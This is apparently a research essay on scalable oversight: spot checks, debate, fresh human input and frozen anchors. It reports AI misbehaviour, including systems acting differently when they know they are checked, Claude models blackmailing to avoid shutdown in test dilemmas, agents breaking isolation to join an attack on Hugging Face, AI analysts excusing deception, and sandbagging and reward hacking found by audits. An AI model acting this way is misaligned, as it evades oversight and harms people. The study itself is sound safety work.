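The system must also be unable to tell which cases people will check. If it could tell, and followed the human standard only in those cases, none of the 1,000 checks would find a departure. The 3/n bound would then put the rate of departures below 0.3 percent, whatever the system did in the other 999,000 cases. The corrected score would fail too, because *H* and *J* would be equal in every checked case.

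This is a realistic worry for some models. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, a late version of o3 kept or broke its promises largely according to what it believed its grader wanted. A partial remedy, described on Arbital, is to choose which cases to check only after the system has decided them, and in a way it can't predict. Christiano expects that this would rarely require a cryptographically secure random number generator. The system could still guess which cases would be checked from other signs, for instance if people only ever checked cases that looked like tests. Christiano also acknowledges that every form of oversight fails if the system is both able and motivated to cut people out.

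Finally, the human verdicts have to be sound. The corrected score converges on the checkers' verdicts, so if they consistently miss a subtle flaw, training will reward it. At Meta, the human-led review process that Luo and Gao used for comparison scored 0.611 out of a possible 1, while the AI judges had reached 0.55 on the same measure. The company had the first reviewer label each conversation without seeing the AI judge's verdict, so that it wouldn't sway them. It also added test items with known answers to the reviewers' queue without telling them, so the reviewers, like the AI, couldn't tell when they were being checked.

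### Aiming checks at disputes

Random checks use most of the available human time on cases where nothing is wrong. With a 5 percent rate of departures, 950 of 1,000 checks only confirm the judge's verdict. Random checks also don't help a person who can't find the flaw in a long piece of work. Debate is meant to solve both problems by having AI systems tell the person where to look.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person judges which model gave the most true and useful information, and only that model wins. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every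 feature of both places, because the debaters have narrowed the choice to a single point about passports.

A dispute over a large claim can narrow to a single fact that a judge can check. Suppose Alice claims to know how many of the numbers up to a million are prime. To challenge her, Bob asks for the count in each half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and Bob picks it. After about 20 such halvings, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, and the judge needs to check only that number.

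Irving and colleagues' central claim was that in debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They presented this as a hypothesis about people and models, and tested only a toy version. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. When debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

"AI Safety via Debate" also gives a theoretical analogy. A judge with limited time who sees only a proposed solution can settle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time.

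Debate still needs human spot checks. Irving and colleagues expected that people wouldn't have time to judge every debate, so they suggested training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it judge most of them. People would then judge a few of the same debates to see how well the model's verdicts matched their own.

### How few human judgments suffice

The 2018 result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved a version for debaters with realistic limits. They showed that a fixed amount of human judgment is enough to verify any computation that takes a feasible (polynomial) number of steps. Their proof requires debaters to predict human judgments very accurately, and it leaves open what happens if some of those judgments are wrong.

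Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how much of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of her calculation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, then checks Alice's result for it against its two inputs. If the calculation has *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million steps. Most of these bits give the step's location. They also proved that if every part of the input matters, the judge has to read at least roughly the logarithm of the input's size. They again assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, and whether real language models come close to these figures is an open question.

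The assumption matters because Bob has to find the error. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater can build a long argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Bob may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to show the judge which step is wrong.

### Arguments that depend on every step

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed a debate in which Bob can challenge Alice without knowing where the flaw in her argument is. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of picking one she is wrong about.

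If Alice says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single false one among those 50 is enough to overturn her argument. A random pick from the 50 might have only a one in 50 chance of finding the error. Under the rules of this debate, Bob can point out that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses.

Li, Xun and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ (unrelated to the correlation above). It is 4 for Alice's first argument and 50 for her second. If she has to defend the chosen paper by splitting it into further claims, and this continues for *d* rounds, one debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ.

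With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, one debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. About 190 debates, each ending in one human judgment, would then catch it with 95 percent probability. If each claim splits into 99 others, checking everything would instead take 970,299 judgments. With a sensitivity of 50, one debate might have only a 1 in 125,000 chance of catching the false claim.

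Li, Xun and colleagues proved that no other method can do substantially better if it treats people as a black box, meaning that it can use their answers to questions but not examine how they reach them. Because of this limit, an honest Alice loses even when she is right if the truth depends on 50 papers out of 99 and she has no less sensitive argument.

Debate also needs two models of about equal ability, at least one of them honest. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on this and propose using a single model that has to prove its work to a checker. Their method succeeds when the result is robust, meaning it would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgments behind it were wrong. The number of judgments to check depends mainly on that share. By the 3/n rule, if a result can tolerate errors in 1 percent of the judgments, about 300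 random checks that find no errors are enough to trust it with 95 percent confidence.

If the result depends on every judgment being right, spot checks aren't enough and the checker has to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest making results more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer, though this doesn't correct mistakes that most people share.

### Disputes without a checkable point

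Many contested cases can't be reduced to a small point for a person to check, even in principle. Two debaters could agree on every fact about the cloud-computing paragraph, including how shaky the 50 percent figure is and what the user asked for, and still disagree about whether the user's responsibility for the claim outweighs the risk of misleading the board. A person can decide this, but it is the question the debate started with, so the debate hasn't reduced how much the person has to judge.

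A close balance of many small considerations is no easier to judge. Each consideration may be simple to check, but a slight change in any of them could change the result, as with the 50 papers out of 99. Contested cases are probably close in this way more often than ordinary ones. Debate is therefore likely to be most useful for finding hidden errors of fact or reasoning, and least useful for deciding between standards. People have to answer questions of standards themselves, though the developer can at least use random checks to measure how often the judge's answers differ from people's.

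Debate also depends on the models disagreeing, but in Irving and colleagues' game both may give the same answer. Training rewards a debater for dissenting when the person would take its side, but this helps only if the model can predict what the person would decide. The nine judges in Kohli's study all disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 items. If two of them had debated one of those items, they might well have started from the same answer and never raised the point on which people disagreed with them. Random checks don't depend on a model to raise an objection, so they would have turned up such an item about once in every 20 cases.

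## Fresh human input at every level

Spot checks come after the last overseer in a chain has reached its verdicts. People can also decide some cases at every level, before the next overseer learns from them. This keeps human influence from falling to zero, but how much remains depends on how many cases people decide and how faithful the AI overseers are.

### How much fresh input a chain needs

A simple model shows how the two are related. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it on a real chain. At each level, people decide a randomly chosen share *a* of the contested cases, and their influence over those cases is complete. The other cases keep a fraction *r*, the retention rate, of the human influence they had at the level before. If human influence at one level is *I*, then at the next level it is

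a + (1 − a) × r × I.

After many levels this figure stops changing. Setting the new value equal to the old one and solving for *I* gives

I = a / (1 − (1 − a)r).

With a retention rate of 0.9, influence settles at 0.53 if people decide 10 percent of the contested cases at each level, and at 0.09 if they decide 1 percent.

| Level | No fresh input | People decide 1% | People decide 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
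| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.09 | 0.53 |

When humans decide 1 percent of the cases at each level, their input hardly matters in a chain of ten levels. It matters more in a chain of 50, but the models still decide most contested cases.

To keep human influence above one half in the long run, people have to decide a share of at least

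a = (1 − r) / (2 − r).

This is about 9 percent of contested cases when *r* is 0.9 and about 1 percent when *r* is 0.99. More human labour can therefore make up for less faithful overseers, and vice versa. Suppose each level produces a million verdicts and 15 percent of them are contested. People would have to decide about 13,600 cases per level when *r* is 0.9 and about 1,500 when it is 0.99. If they couldn't tell which cases were contested, those numbers would rise to about 91,000 and 9,900. One half is also a fairly low target. Keeping influence at 90 percent would require people to decide 47 percent of contested cases when *r* is 0.9 and 8 percent when it is 0.99.

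Computing time can sometimes replace human labour. In the earlier example with two standards, an overseer that learned from one verdict had a retention rate of 0.53, and one that learned from ten had a rate of 0.998. This reduces the share of cases that people must decide from 32 percent to 0.2 percent if they are to keep half the influence. But extra verdicts can't correct a misreading that every overseer shares, so compensating for that kind of error still takes human input.

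The model could understate or overstate people's influence. It assumes that a human decision affects only the case it settles, but an overseer may also apply what it learns from that decision to similar cases. On the other hand, if human verdicts make up a tenth of the training data and conflict with the rest, an overseer that adopts whichever standard best fits the data might ignore them altogether. Developers could prevent this by giving human verdicts extra weight, as the corrected score does for random checks after the fact.

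Fresh input also changes which people have influence. With *r* at 0.9 and *a* at 10 percent, total human influence after ten levels is 0.58, but only 0.12 comes from the people at the start. Without fresh input, they would have kept 0.35. If the people at later levels hold a different standard, the chain will mostly follow theirs, so it matters who may revise the standard.

### Models that retrain on their own outputs

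The closest evidence on fresh input comes from models retrained on their own outputs, with some real data or human choices added each round.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a very small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the articles, the model generated the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They then trained a new model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and continued this process for nine generations. They measured *perplexity*, which is higher the worse a model predicts real text. The model trained on the real articles scored 34.

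Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations that saw none of the original articles, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data. Li and colleagues point out in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that the two conditions also differed in training length, with five passes through the training data for the first group and ten for the second. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from the original data.

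The mathematics in the same paper doesn't settle this either. Shumailov and colleagues describe each new dataset as a mixture of the newest model's outputs, older data and original data, but they set the share of original data to zero to prove that collapse is inevitable. In the simplest case, the chain ends up producing a single output forever. The proof doesn't cover a chain in which some original data returns at every generation.

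Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, analysed such a chain. In each round, a model produces *K* candidate outputs and a person picks one. The next model trains on a mixture of the outputs people picked and samples from a fixed reference. They proved that if the reference makes up more than (K − 1)/K of the mixture, the chain approaches the same end point wherever it starts. That means more than half of the data with two candidates, and more than 90 percent with ten. These shares are sufficient, but nobody knows whether smaller ones would also work. In the limit of unlimited candidates, a much smaller share can be enough.

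Without a reference, the chain still converges, but a tiny change in people's preferences can completely change its end point. In the limiting case, suppose half of the paragraphs a model writes for company boards contain a caveat. If people are 1 percent more likely to pick a paragraph when it has a caveat, each round multiplies the odds of a caveat by 1.01. After about 460 rounds, 99 percent of the paragraphs have one, compared with only 1 percent if people had preferred paragraphs without caveats by the same margin.

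Now suppose a tenth of the training data in every round comes from a reference in which half the paragraphs have caveats. The share of paragraphs with caveats settles at 52 percent if people slightly prefer caveats and at 48 percent if they slightly prefer paragraphs without them.

By the swap test, people have far more influence in the chain without a reference, since reversing their slight preference reverses nearly every verdict. But a slight error in recording that preference would do the same. The reference protects the chain from such errors by making it less responsive to the people who choose. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on what the reference contains. Zhao and colleagues allow it to be either real data or the model that the chain started with. If it is the starting model, that model's defaults keep the chain stable, so a stable chain doesn't necessarily follow people's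 preferences.

More human input can even make matters worse when several models learn from one another. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) trained two image generators in a loop, each partly on the other's pictures. A scoring rule stood in for the people choosing pictures, and it favoured warm colours for the first model and cool colours for the second. At first, half of each model's training data was chosen pictures and half was real ones. The researchers then gave the first model 2,000 more chosen pictures per round, raising their share from 50 to 60 percent.

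When the first model took no more than 30 percent of its artificial data from the second, the extra pictures brought it closer to its own colour preference. When it took a larger share from the second model, which had the opposite preference, the extra pictures could push it further away. The share of real pictures also fell, from 50 to 40 percent, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of human choice. But Zhang and colleagues show mathematically that the same thing can happen. Even if the chosen data would improve a model on its own, the second model's reaction can more than undo the improvement.

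This is a problem for the formula above, which assumes one chain and one group of people. A developer whose models learn partly from other companies' models may add more of its own people's judgments and yet get less of what those people want. Zhang and colleagues also proved, under fairly strong assumptions, that the whole system settles if every round includes enough real data. Under the same assumptions, its distance from a system trained only on real data grows at most in proportion to the share of artificial data.

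### How far data quality stands in for values

These studies support the general point that values can last in a chain if they enter at every round, but tend to fade if they enter only at the start. The specific numbers don't carry over to values. Keeping a tenth of the original Wikipedia articles may be enough for a small model to go on writing passable English, but this doesn't show whether a tenth of contested cases would be enough to maintain a human standard.

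The measurements also differ, because people with very different values would accept the same test of a model's English but not the same test of whether the board paragraph needs a caveat. "Real data" also means something different in the two settings. Human writing supports both sides of the caveat question, so mixing more of it into the training data could keep a model fluent without changing its default. To preserve a standard, the human data added at each level has to include people's decisions on cases where the standard and the default conflict.

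### Frozen anchors

Asking people for new decisions at every level is expensive. It is cheaper to collect one set of human decisions, keep it out of all training, and compare every later overseer's decisions with it.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies this idea to a common problem in monitoring AI products. A company uses an AI judge to score its chatbot's answers, and the scores begin to fall. The company can't tell from the scores alone whether the chatbot got worse or the judge's supplier updated the judge without telling anyone.

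Li's solution is a set of up to 200 answers that people have already scored. The current judge rescores them at regular intervals, mixed in with its ordinary work. The answers and the human scores never change, so a systematic shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from a change in the judge, not in the chatbot.

To decide when the gap has moved, Li bets repeatedly that the judge has changed. Each bet starts with a stake of 1, and an alarm is raised if the stake grows to 100. If the judge has not changed, the odds are fair and the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 percent. Li ran ten bets at once, for higher and lower marks on each of five qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, so the chance of any false alarm was at most 10 percent, no matter how long the monitoring ran. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary statistical test after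 every new score, raised a false alarm on the same data in 75 percent of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Li tested the anchors on a real change of judge, from one version of Google's Gemini to another. The second version gave marks up to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Anchors | How often the judge scored one | Change detected: chatbot answers | Change detected: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
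| 50 | Every 20th item | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | Every 8th item | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | Every 5th item | 100% | 83% |

With too few anchors, the system can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the chatbot, which can be worse than a missed alarm. When Li made the judge artificially harsher and used only 50 anchors, the system attributed the falling scores to the chatbot in 98 of 120 runs, because the scores set off an alarm long before the anchors could show that the judge was responsible. With 200 anchors, scored every fifth item, it never made this mistake.

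The method compares averages over all topics, so it can easily miss a judge that has changed on only one topic. The human scores can also go out of date. If people's standards have changed since they scored the anchors, a gap between the judge's scores and the human scores no longer shows that the judge is at fault, and somebody has to score the anchors again.

A developer could use the same set of human-judged cases, or anchors, at every level of a training chain to track how far the verdicts have moved from the original human ones. The set should consist of contested cases, because only those can show that models' defaults are replacing the human standard. If 15 percent of 200 anchors are contested, only 30 are useful for this purpose. Training the next overseer on the anchors to correct a change would spoil them as a test, because the overseer might learn those 200 answers without learning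 the standard behind them.

### What the record leaves open

Frozen labels also don't cover new kinds of cases. Two groups of people could agree on all 200 anchors and still disagree about a request nobody foresaw when writing the labels. Li and colleagues' proof about shared records implies that no number of overseers reading only the anchors could settle which group's view to follow.

The missing information needn't always come from a person. Li and colleagues describe a coding agent that has to update an online service it reaches through a nickname. If a hidden setting points the nickname to a different service, the agent's commands and the replies it receives may look exactly the same. A verified identifier would show which service the agent had reached, and software can check this once the monitors have the identifier.

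Extra information is enough if it lets the monitor distinguish any two situations that call for different verdicts. In the coding agent's case, an identifier is enough. In a new dispute about standards, the monitor needs to know what the people in charge want, and only they can supply that. The proof applies to monitors that are never wrong, though. A monitor that guesses from the old labels may still be right most of the time, especially if the new cases resemble the old ones.

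People cannot always supply all their input in advance and approve a system once and for all. Li and colleagues prove that no general procedure for doing this works for every possible system. Suppose a system runs another program in the background and switches to a new goal if that program ever stops. Knowing whether the system will keep its goal for ever requires knowing whether the program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can work this out for every program. Developers can still usefully test a limited number of steps, or build only systems that are easier to analyse. But the lack of a universal guarantee is a reason to keep checking a system while it runs.

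### How far apart the checks can be

Li and colleagues also calculate how many steps a system can take between checks. Suppose each step is right with a probability of at least *p*, provided all the steps before it were right. The probability that *L* steps in a row are right is then at least p^L. If the developer wants this to stay above a target τ, the largest number of steps between checks is

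L = ln τ / ln p,

rounded down. With *p* at 0.95 and a target of 0.5, checks can be 13 steps apart. Raising *p* to 0.99 allows 68 steps, while raising the target to 0.9 at the original *p* allows only two.

The benefit depends heavily on how good the checks are. A 100-step chain with a check after every 13 steps has eight checks. If each one corrects 99 percent of the errors that reach it, the chance that at least one leaves an error in place is at most 3.8 percent. If each corrected only 80 percent, that bound would rise to 56 percent.

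Li and colleagues had in mind a single agent working on a long task, but the calculation also fits human influence. Suppose people decide every contested case afresh at certain levels and none in between. If each later level retains a fraction r of human influence, r^L remains after L levels. Human influence then stays above one half for 13 levels when r is 0.95, and for six when r is 0.9.

This lets developers choose how to distribute a fixed amount of human work. At a retention rate of 0.9, deciding all contested cases at every tenth level takes as much work as deciding a tenth of them at every level. Concentrating the work gives people an average influence of 0.65, compared with 0.53 when it is spread out, because nobody spends time on cases that people decided only a level or two earlier. But when the work is concentrated, influence falls to 0.39 just before each new round of human decisions.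 Spreading the work out is probably safer for a developer that releases a model at every level, since some releases would otherwise come when human influence was lowest.

With the retention rate of real chains still unknown, a developer who overestimated it would leave the checks too far apart.

### Written principles at every level

People can give overseers at every level the same constitution with almost no effort, so overseers at level 20 receive exactly the same text as those at level 1. If its wording settled 60 percent of contested cases so clearly that every overseer applied it the same way, human influence could never fall below 0.6. At a retention rate of 0.9, people would otherwise have to decide 13 percent of contested cases afresh at every level to keep it that high.

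There is some direct evidence that changing a model's written specification changes its values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, before the usual training on examples of good behaviour. Two models that received identical examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents discussed different specifications. This is close to the human half of the swap test on a single level, because the written standard changed while the rest of the alignment training stayed the same.

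But overseers have to interpret the text, and their interpretation can change even if the wording doesn't. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, shows how much can depend on interpretation. It examined why Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time, averaged over three such tests.

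Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting the temptation in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1 percent. A much smaller dataset, in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice in line with Anthropic's constitution, worked equally well. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour than the models trained on dilemmas the assistant faced.

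Kutasov and colleagues concluded that teaching principles can work better than showing good behaviour alone, and that doing both seems to work best. They also think the original problem arose because earlier safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat and hardly covered situations in which Claude could act on its own. In those situations, the model apparently fell back on what it had learned from its initial training text, including stories about rogue AIs. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. This matches the argument for dilution, which predicts that a model will follow its own dispositions where people have given it little guidance.

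To make the advice dataset, the researchers had Claude write the dilemmas, improve them and draft the answers. Claude then reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. Without this last step, the trained model misbehaved 19 percent of the time instead of about 1 percent. People had written the constitution, but the most important step in turning it into training data depended on a model's interpretation of it.

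This is reassuring for blackmail, where hardly anyone disputes how the constitution applies, but less so for contested cases. If Claude read an ambiguous passage as calling for a caveat, the rewritten answers would contain caveats, and the next model would learn that reading as though it were part of the constitution. That model might then rewrite the answers for its successor. Each model would consult the original text, but it would have learned how to read it from the model before. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this, because they didn't vary the constitution or repeat the process over several levels.

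Principles can also fail to generalise to situations outside the training data. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results on dilemmas, where some kinds of training generalised much better than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in that test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer who checked only familiar cases could wrongly conclude that a principle had survived at every level.

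OpenAI has moved towards less detailed rules. Its October 2026 Model Spec is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI removed much of the detailed guidance on style and relies more on models' judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. People still set firm limits, and models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want.

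This may well produce better behaviour, because broad values explained with reasons seem to carry over to new situations better than examples alone. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter. But this approach leaves more interpretation to the models. Two overseers could both try to respect "human agency" and still disagree about whether a user who takes responsibility for an overconfident claim should get the paragraph without a caveat. If people never review such decisions, the broader wording probably reduces human influence over them, even if most people would be happy with the results.

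### A person at every step

Iterated amplification, the 2018 proposal by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, goes furthest in keeping people involved, because a person helps produce the answers that each new model learns from. For the board paragraph, the person might ask one copy of the current model how reliable the 50 percent figure is, and another what the board is likely to do with it. The person then uses the answers to decide whether the paragraph needs a caveat.

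In the formula, *a* is 100 percent for any decision the person makes this way, and the retention rate no longer affects that decision, though it still affects everything the person delegates. If the person asks a copy whether a caveat is needed and accepts the reply, the verdict depends on what that copy learned at earlier levels. People therefore keep their influence only if they decide questions of standards themselves and delegate questions of fact.

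The drawback is that somebody has to split up and recombine an enormous number of training questions. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei therefore proposed training a second model to imitate how the person divides questions and combines answers. This model then does the work for most of the training data, while the person continues to supply some examples. Their experiments don't show how well such a model would capture human standards, because the tasks were simple algorithmic ones and a program took the place of the person.

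Once the imitator takes over, *a* drops from 100 percent to the share of questions that people still handle. If people keep handling a random sample of the current questions, and the imitator keeps learning from them, the chain still receives fresh human input. If they stop, the imitator decides new questions by guessing only from how a person handled earlier, easier ones.

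## What human checkers can see and judge

The calculations for spot checks and for fresh input assume that a person's verdict is independent of the models. If a checker accepts whatever an AI system proposes, the human score equals the judge's, and the correction changes nothing. Deferring only some of the time also reduces human influence. With a retention rate of 0.9, people who decide 10 percent of contested cases at every level keep 53 percent of the influence. If they go along with the AI in half of those cases, they decide only 5 percent themselves, and their influence settles at 34 percent. If they go along with it in nine out of ten, their influence settles at 9 percent.

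Checkers increasingly rely on other AI systems to identify what is in the material they review. An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how far this reliance can go.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test began communicating on a message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside investigators spend six days on its premises studying what had happened. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

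The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Each recorded a single agent's actions and reasoning, often over many millions of tokens. The agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (2026), Albergotti estimates that the transcripts alone contain about as much text as 10,000 novels. Three people each reading a novel a day would need about nine years to read that much.

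The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI analysts, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and often managed large trees of other agents. The analysts looked for patterns and chose a few passages for the people to inspect.

Some of the analysts' mistakes were mundane. One overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. But the analysts also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one episode, an agent's behavior was plainly malicious and deceptive, but the analyst didn't clearly say so. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the episode, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board.

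The second reviewer was supposed to catch this kind of error but made it worse. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, making up about 5 percent of the agents. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. That may partly explain the result, but only a comparison with analysts from another company could show whether it does.

The investigators tried to spot-check the analysts' work, but the selected passages were hard to interpret without a lot of context. The analysts' reports ran to well over a thousand pages, many of them hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR writes that the investigators "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent". They expected that errors remained, and suspected that the analysts' summaries had made the agents look better intentioned, or more impressive, than they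 were. They saw no sign that an analyst had lied but weren't confident that they would have noticed. The investigators also misread some of the material themselves. Until their third visit, for example, they thought a name that appeared throughout the messages was a phase of a project, when it usually referred to an agent that was organising much of the work.

METR argues that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. A reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but nobody had that much time. METR's argument seems right, and the public learned far more from a flawed investigation than it would have from none. Some findings were easier to verify than others. The investigators tested their method for estimating when each action took place by comparing its results with exact times that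 OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. There is no equally simple test of whether an analyst has been too charitable about an agent's motives.

Three other people with a stricter idea of what counts as deception, doing the same job with the same analysts, might have described the selected passages more harshly. But they could not have applied that standard to passages that no analyst showed them.

### What a filter lets through

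Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, analyse what happens when a model's developer, whom they call the owner, and the public take turns filtering the model's outputs according to different preferences. In each round, the owner selects from the current model's outputs, and the next model trains on the selection. The public then selects from the new model's outputs, for instance by sharing or upvoting them, and these selections join the data for later rounds.

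Each selection is partly random. When a curator picks one output from a pool, the chance of picking output *x* is

e^r(x) / Σ_y e^r(y),

where *r* is the curator's score for an output and the sum covers the whole pool. An output that scores one point higher than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be the one picked. Falahati and colleagues assume that both parties always choose in this way, that their preferences never change, and that each new model exactly reproduces the mix of outputs selected for it. They also assume that the original data shrinks to a negligible share of the total.

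One of their theorems covers the case where the owner and the public share no favourite outputs. In the long run only the owner's favourites survive, and the public's preferences determine which of those remain. Suppose the owner gives top marks to two versions of the cloud-computing paragraph, one formal and one chatty, neither with a caveat. The public wants a caveat above all, but otherwise prefers formal writing. The process ends with the formal version, which has no caveat.

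The supporting experiments are small. In one, simulated points on a plane ended up in the part of the owner's region that the public liked best. In another, the owner wanted GPT-2, a small and old language model, to write shorter responses than the public wanted, and the responses settled at around four words. The paper gives the owner's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, and the result would fit the theorem only if the second range is correct.

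Going first doesn't guarantee this advantage. If each party's selection fed directly into the next and the pools were large, the output with the highest combined score would win after many rounds, whoever went first. For example, if the owner scores a paragraph 1.0 without a caveat and 0.9 with one, while the public scores them 0 and 1, the version with the caveat wins by 1.9 to 1.0. The owner seems to have power in the model because only its selections train the next model, while the public's are just added to a growing dataset. A filter that only favors one option therefore threatens human influence much less than one that can exclude an option.

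AI filters in review chains can often keep decisions from people, because people can't overrule a decision on a case they never see. If a filter sends people 100 of 1,000 contested cases, they directly decide at most 10 percent of them, however careful they are. They influence the other 900 only to the extent that the filter still reflects their judgment. Developers can prevent this by also showing people a random sample of the cases the filter held back.

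It also helps if outsiders can understand how the transcripts were selected. OpenAI first gave the METR and Redwood investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that the material was incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196. These were chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, which depends much less on somebody's idea of what was relevant.

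How much a filter misses depends on the kind of misbehaviour. In a pilot study, Hall and Thompson (2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*) had several models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, audit human-labelled agent transcripts for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) and sandbagging (hiding an ability). When the strongest auditors wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent transcripts, they caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging. Catching more meant raising more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but don't seem feasible where it is vital to catch nearly every case.

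Suppose an auditor with these error rates reads 100,000 transcripts, of which 1,000 contain sandbagging. It flags 800 of these, along with 4,950 that contain none. People then have to read 5,750 transcripts to find the 800, and they never see the other 200. If only 100 transcripts contained sandbagging, fewer than 2 percent of the flags would be correct.

Estimating how common sandbagging is doesn't require finding every case. If the auditor flags a share *f* of all transcripts, the true share is

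(f − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05).

In the first example, *f* is 5.75 percent, and the formula correctly estimates the rate of misbehaviour at 1 percent. But when misbehaviour is rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the real false-alarm rate were 4 percent and the formula still used 5, the estimate would be below zero. Developers would still need people to label enough ordinary transcripts to measure that rate accurately.

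### Do people improve on the AI they check?

Even when the right case reaches a person, the person may not improve on the AI's verdict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations to compare experiments that used different measures.

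Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The outcome depended mainly on which was better to begin with. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In two tasks from one research team, the AI was right 73 percent of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI by itself. They identified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment. That is discouraging for oversight chains, because developers want them most for work that AI systems do better than people.

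The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI, but newer systems show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53. In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combinations scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents did nearly all of the work for this update, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and used a model from a different family to audit more, though that model may share some of the same errors.

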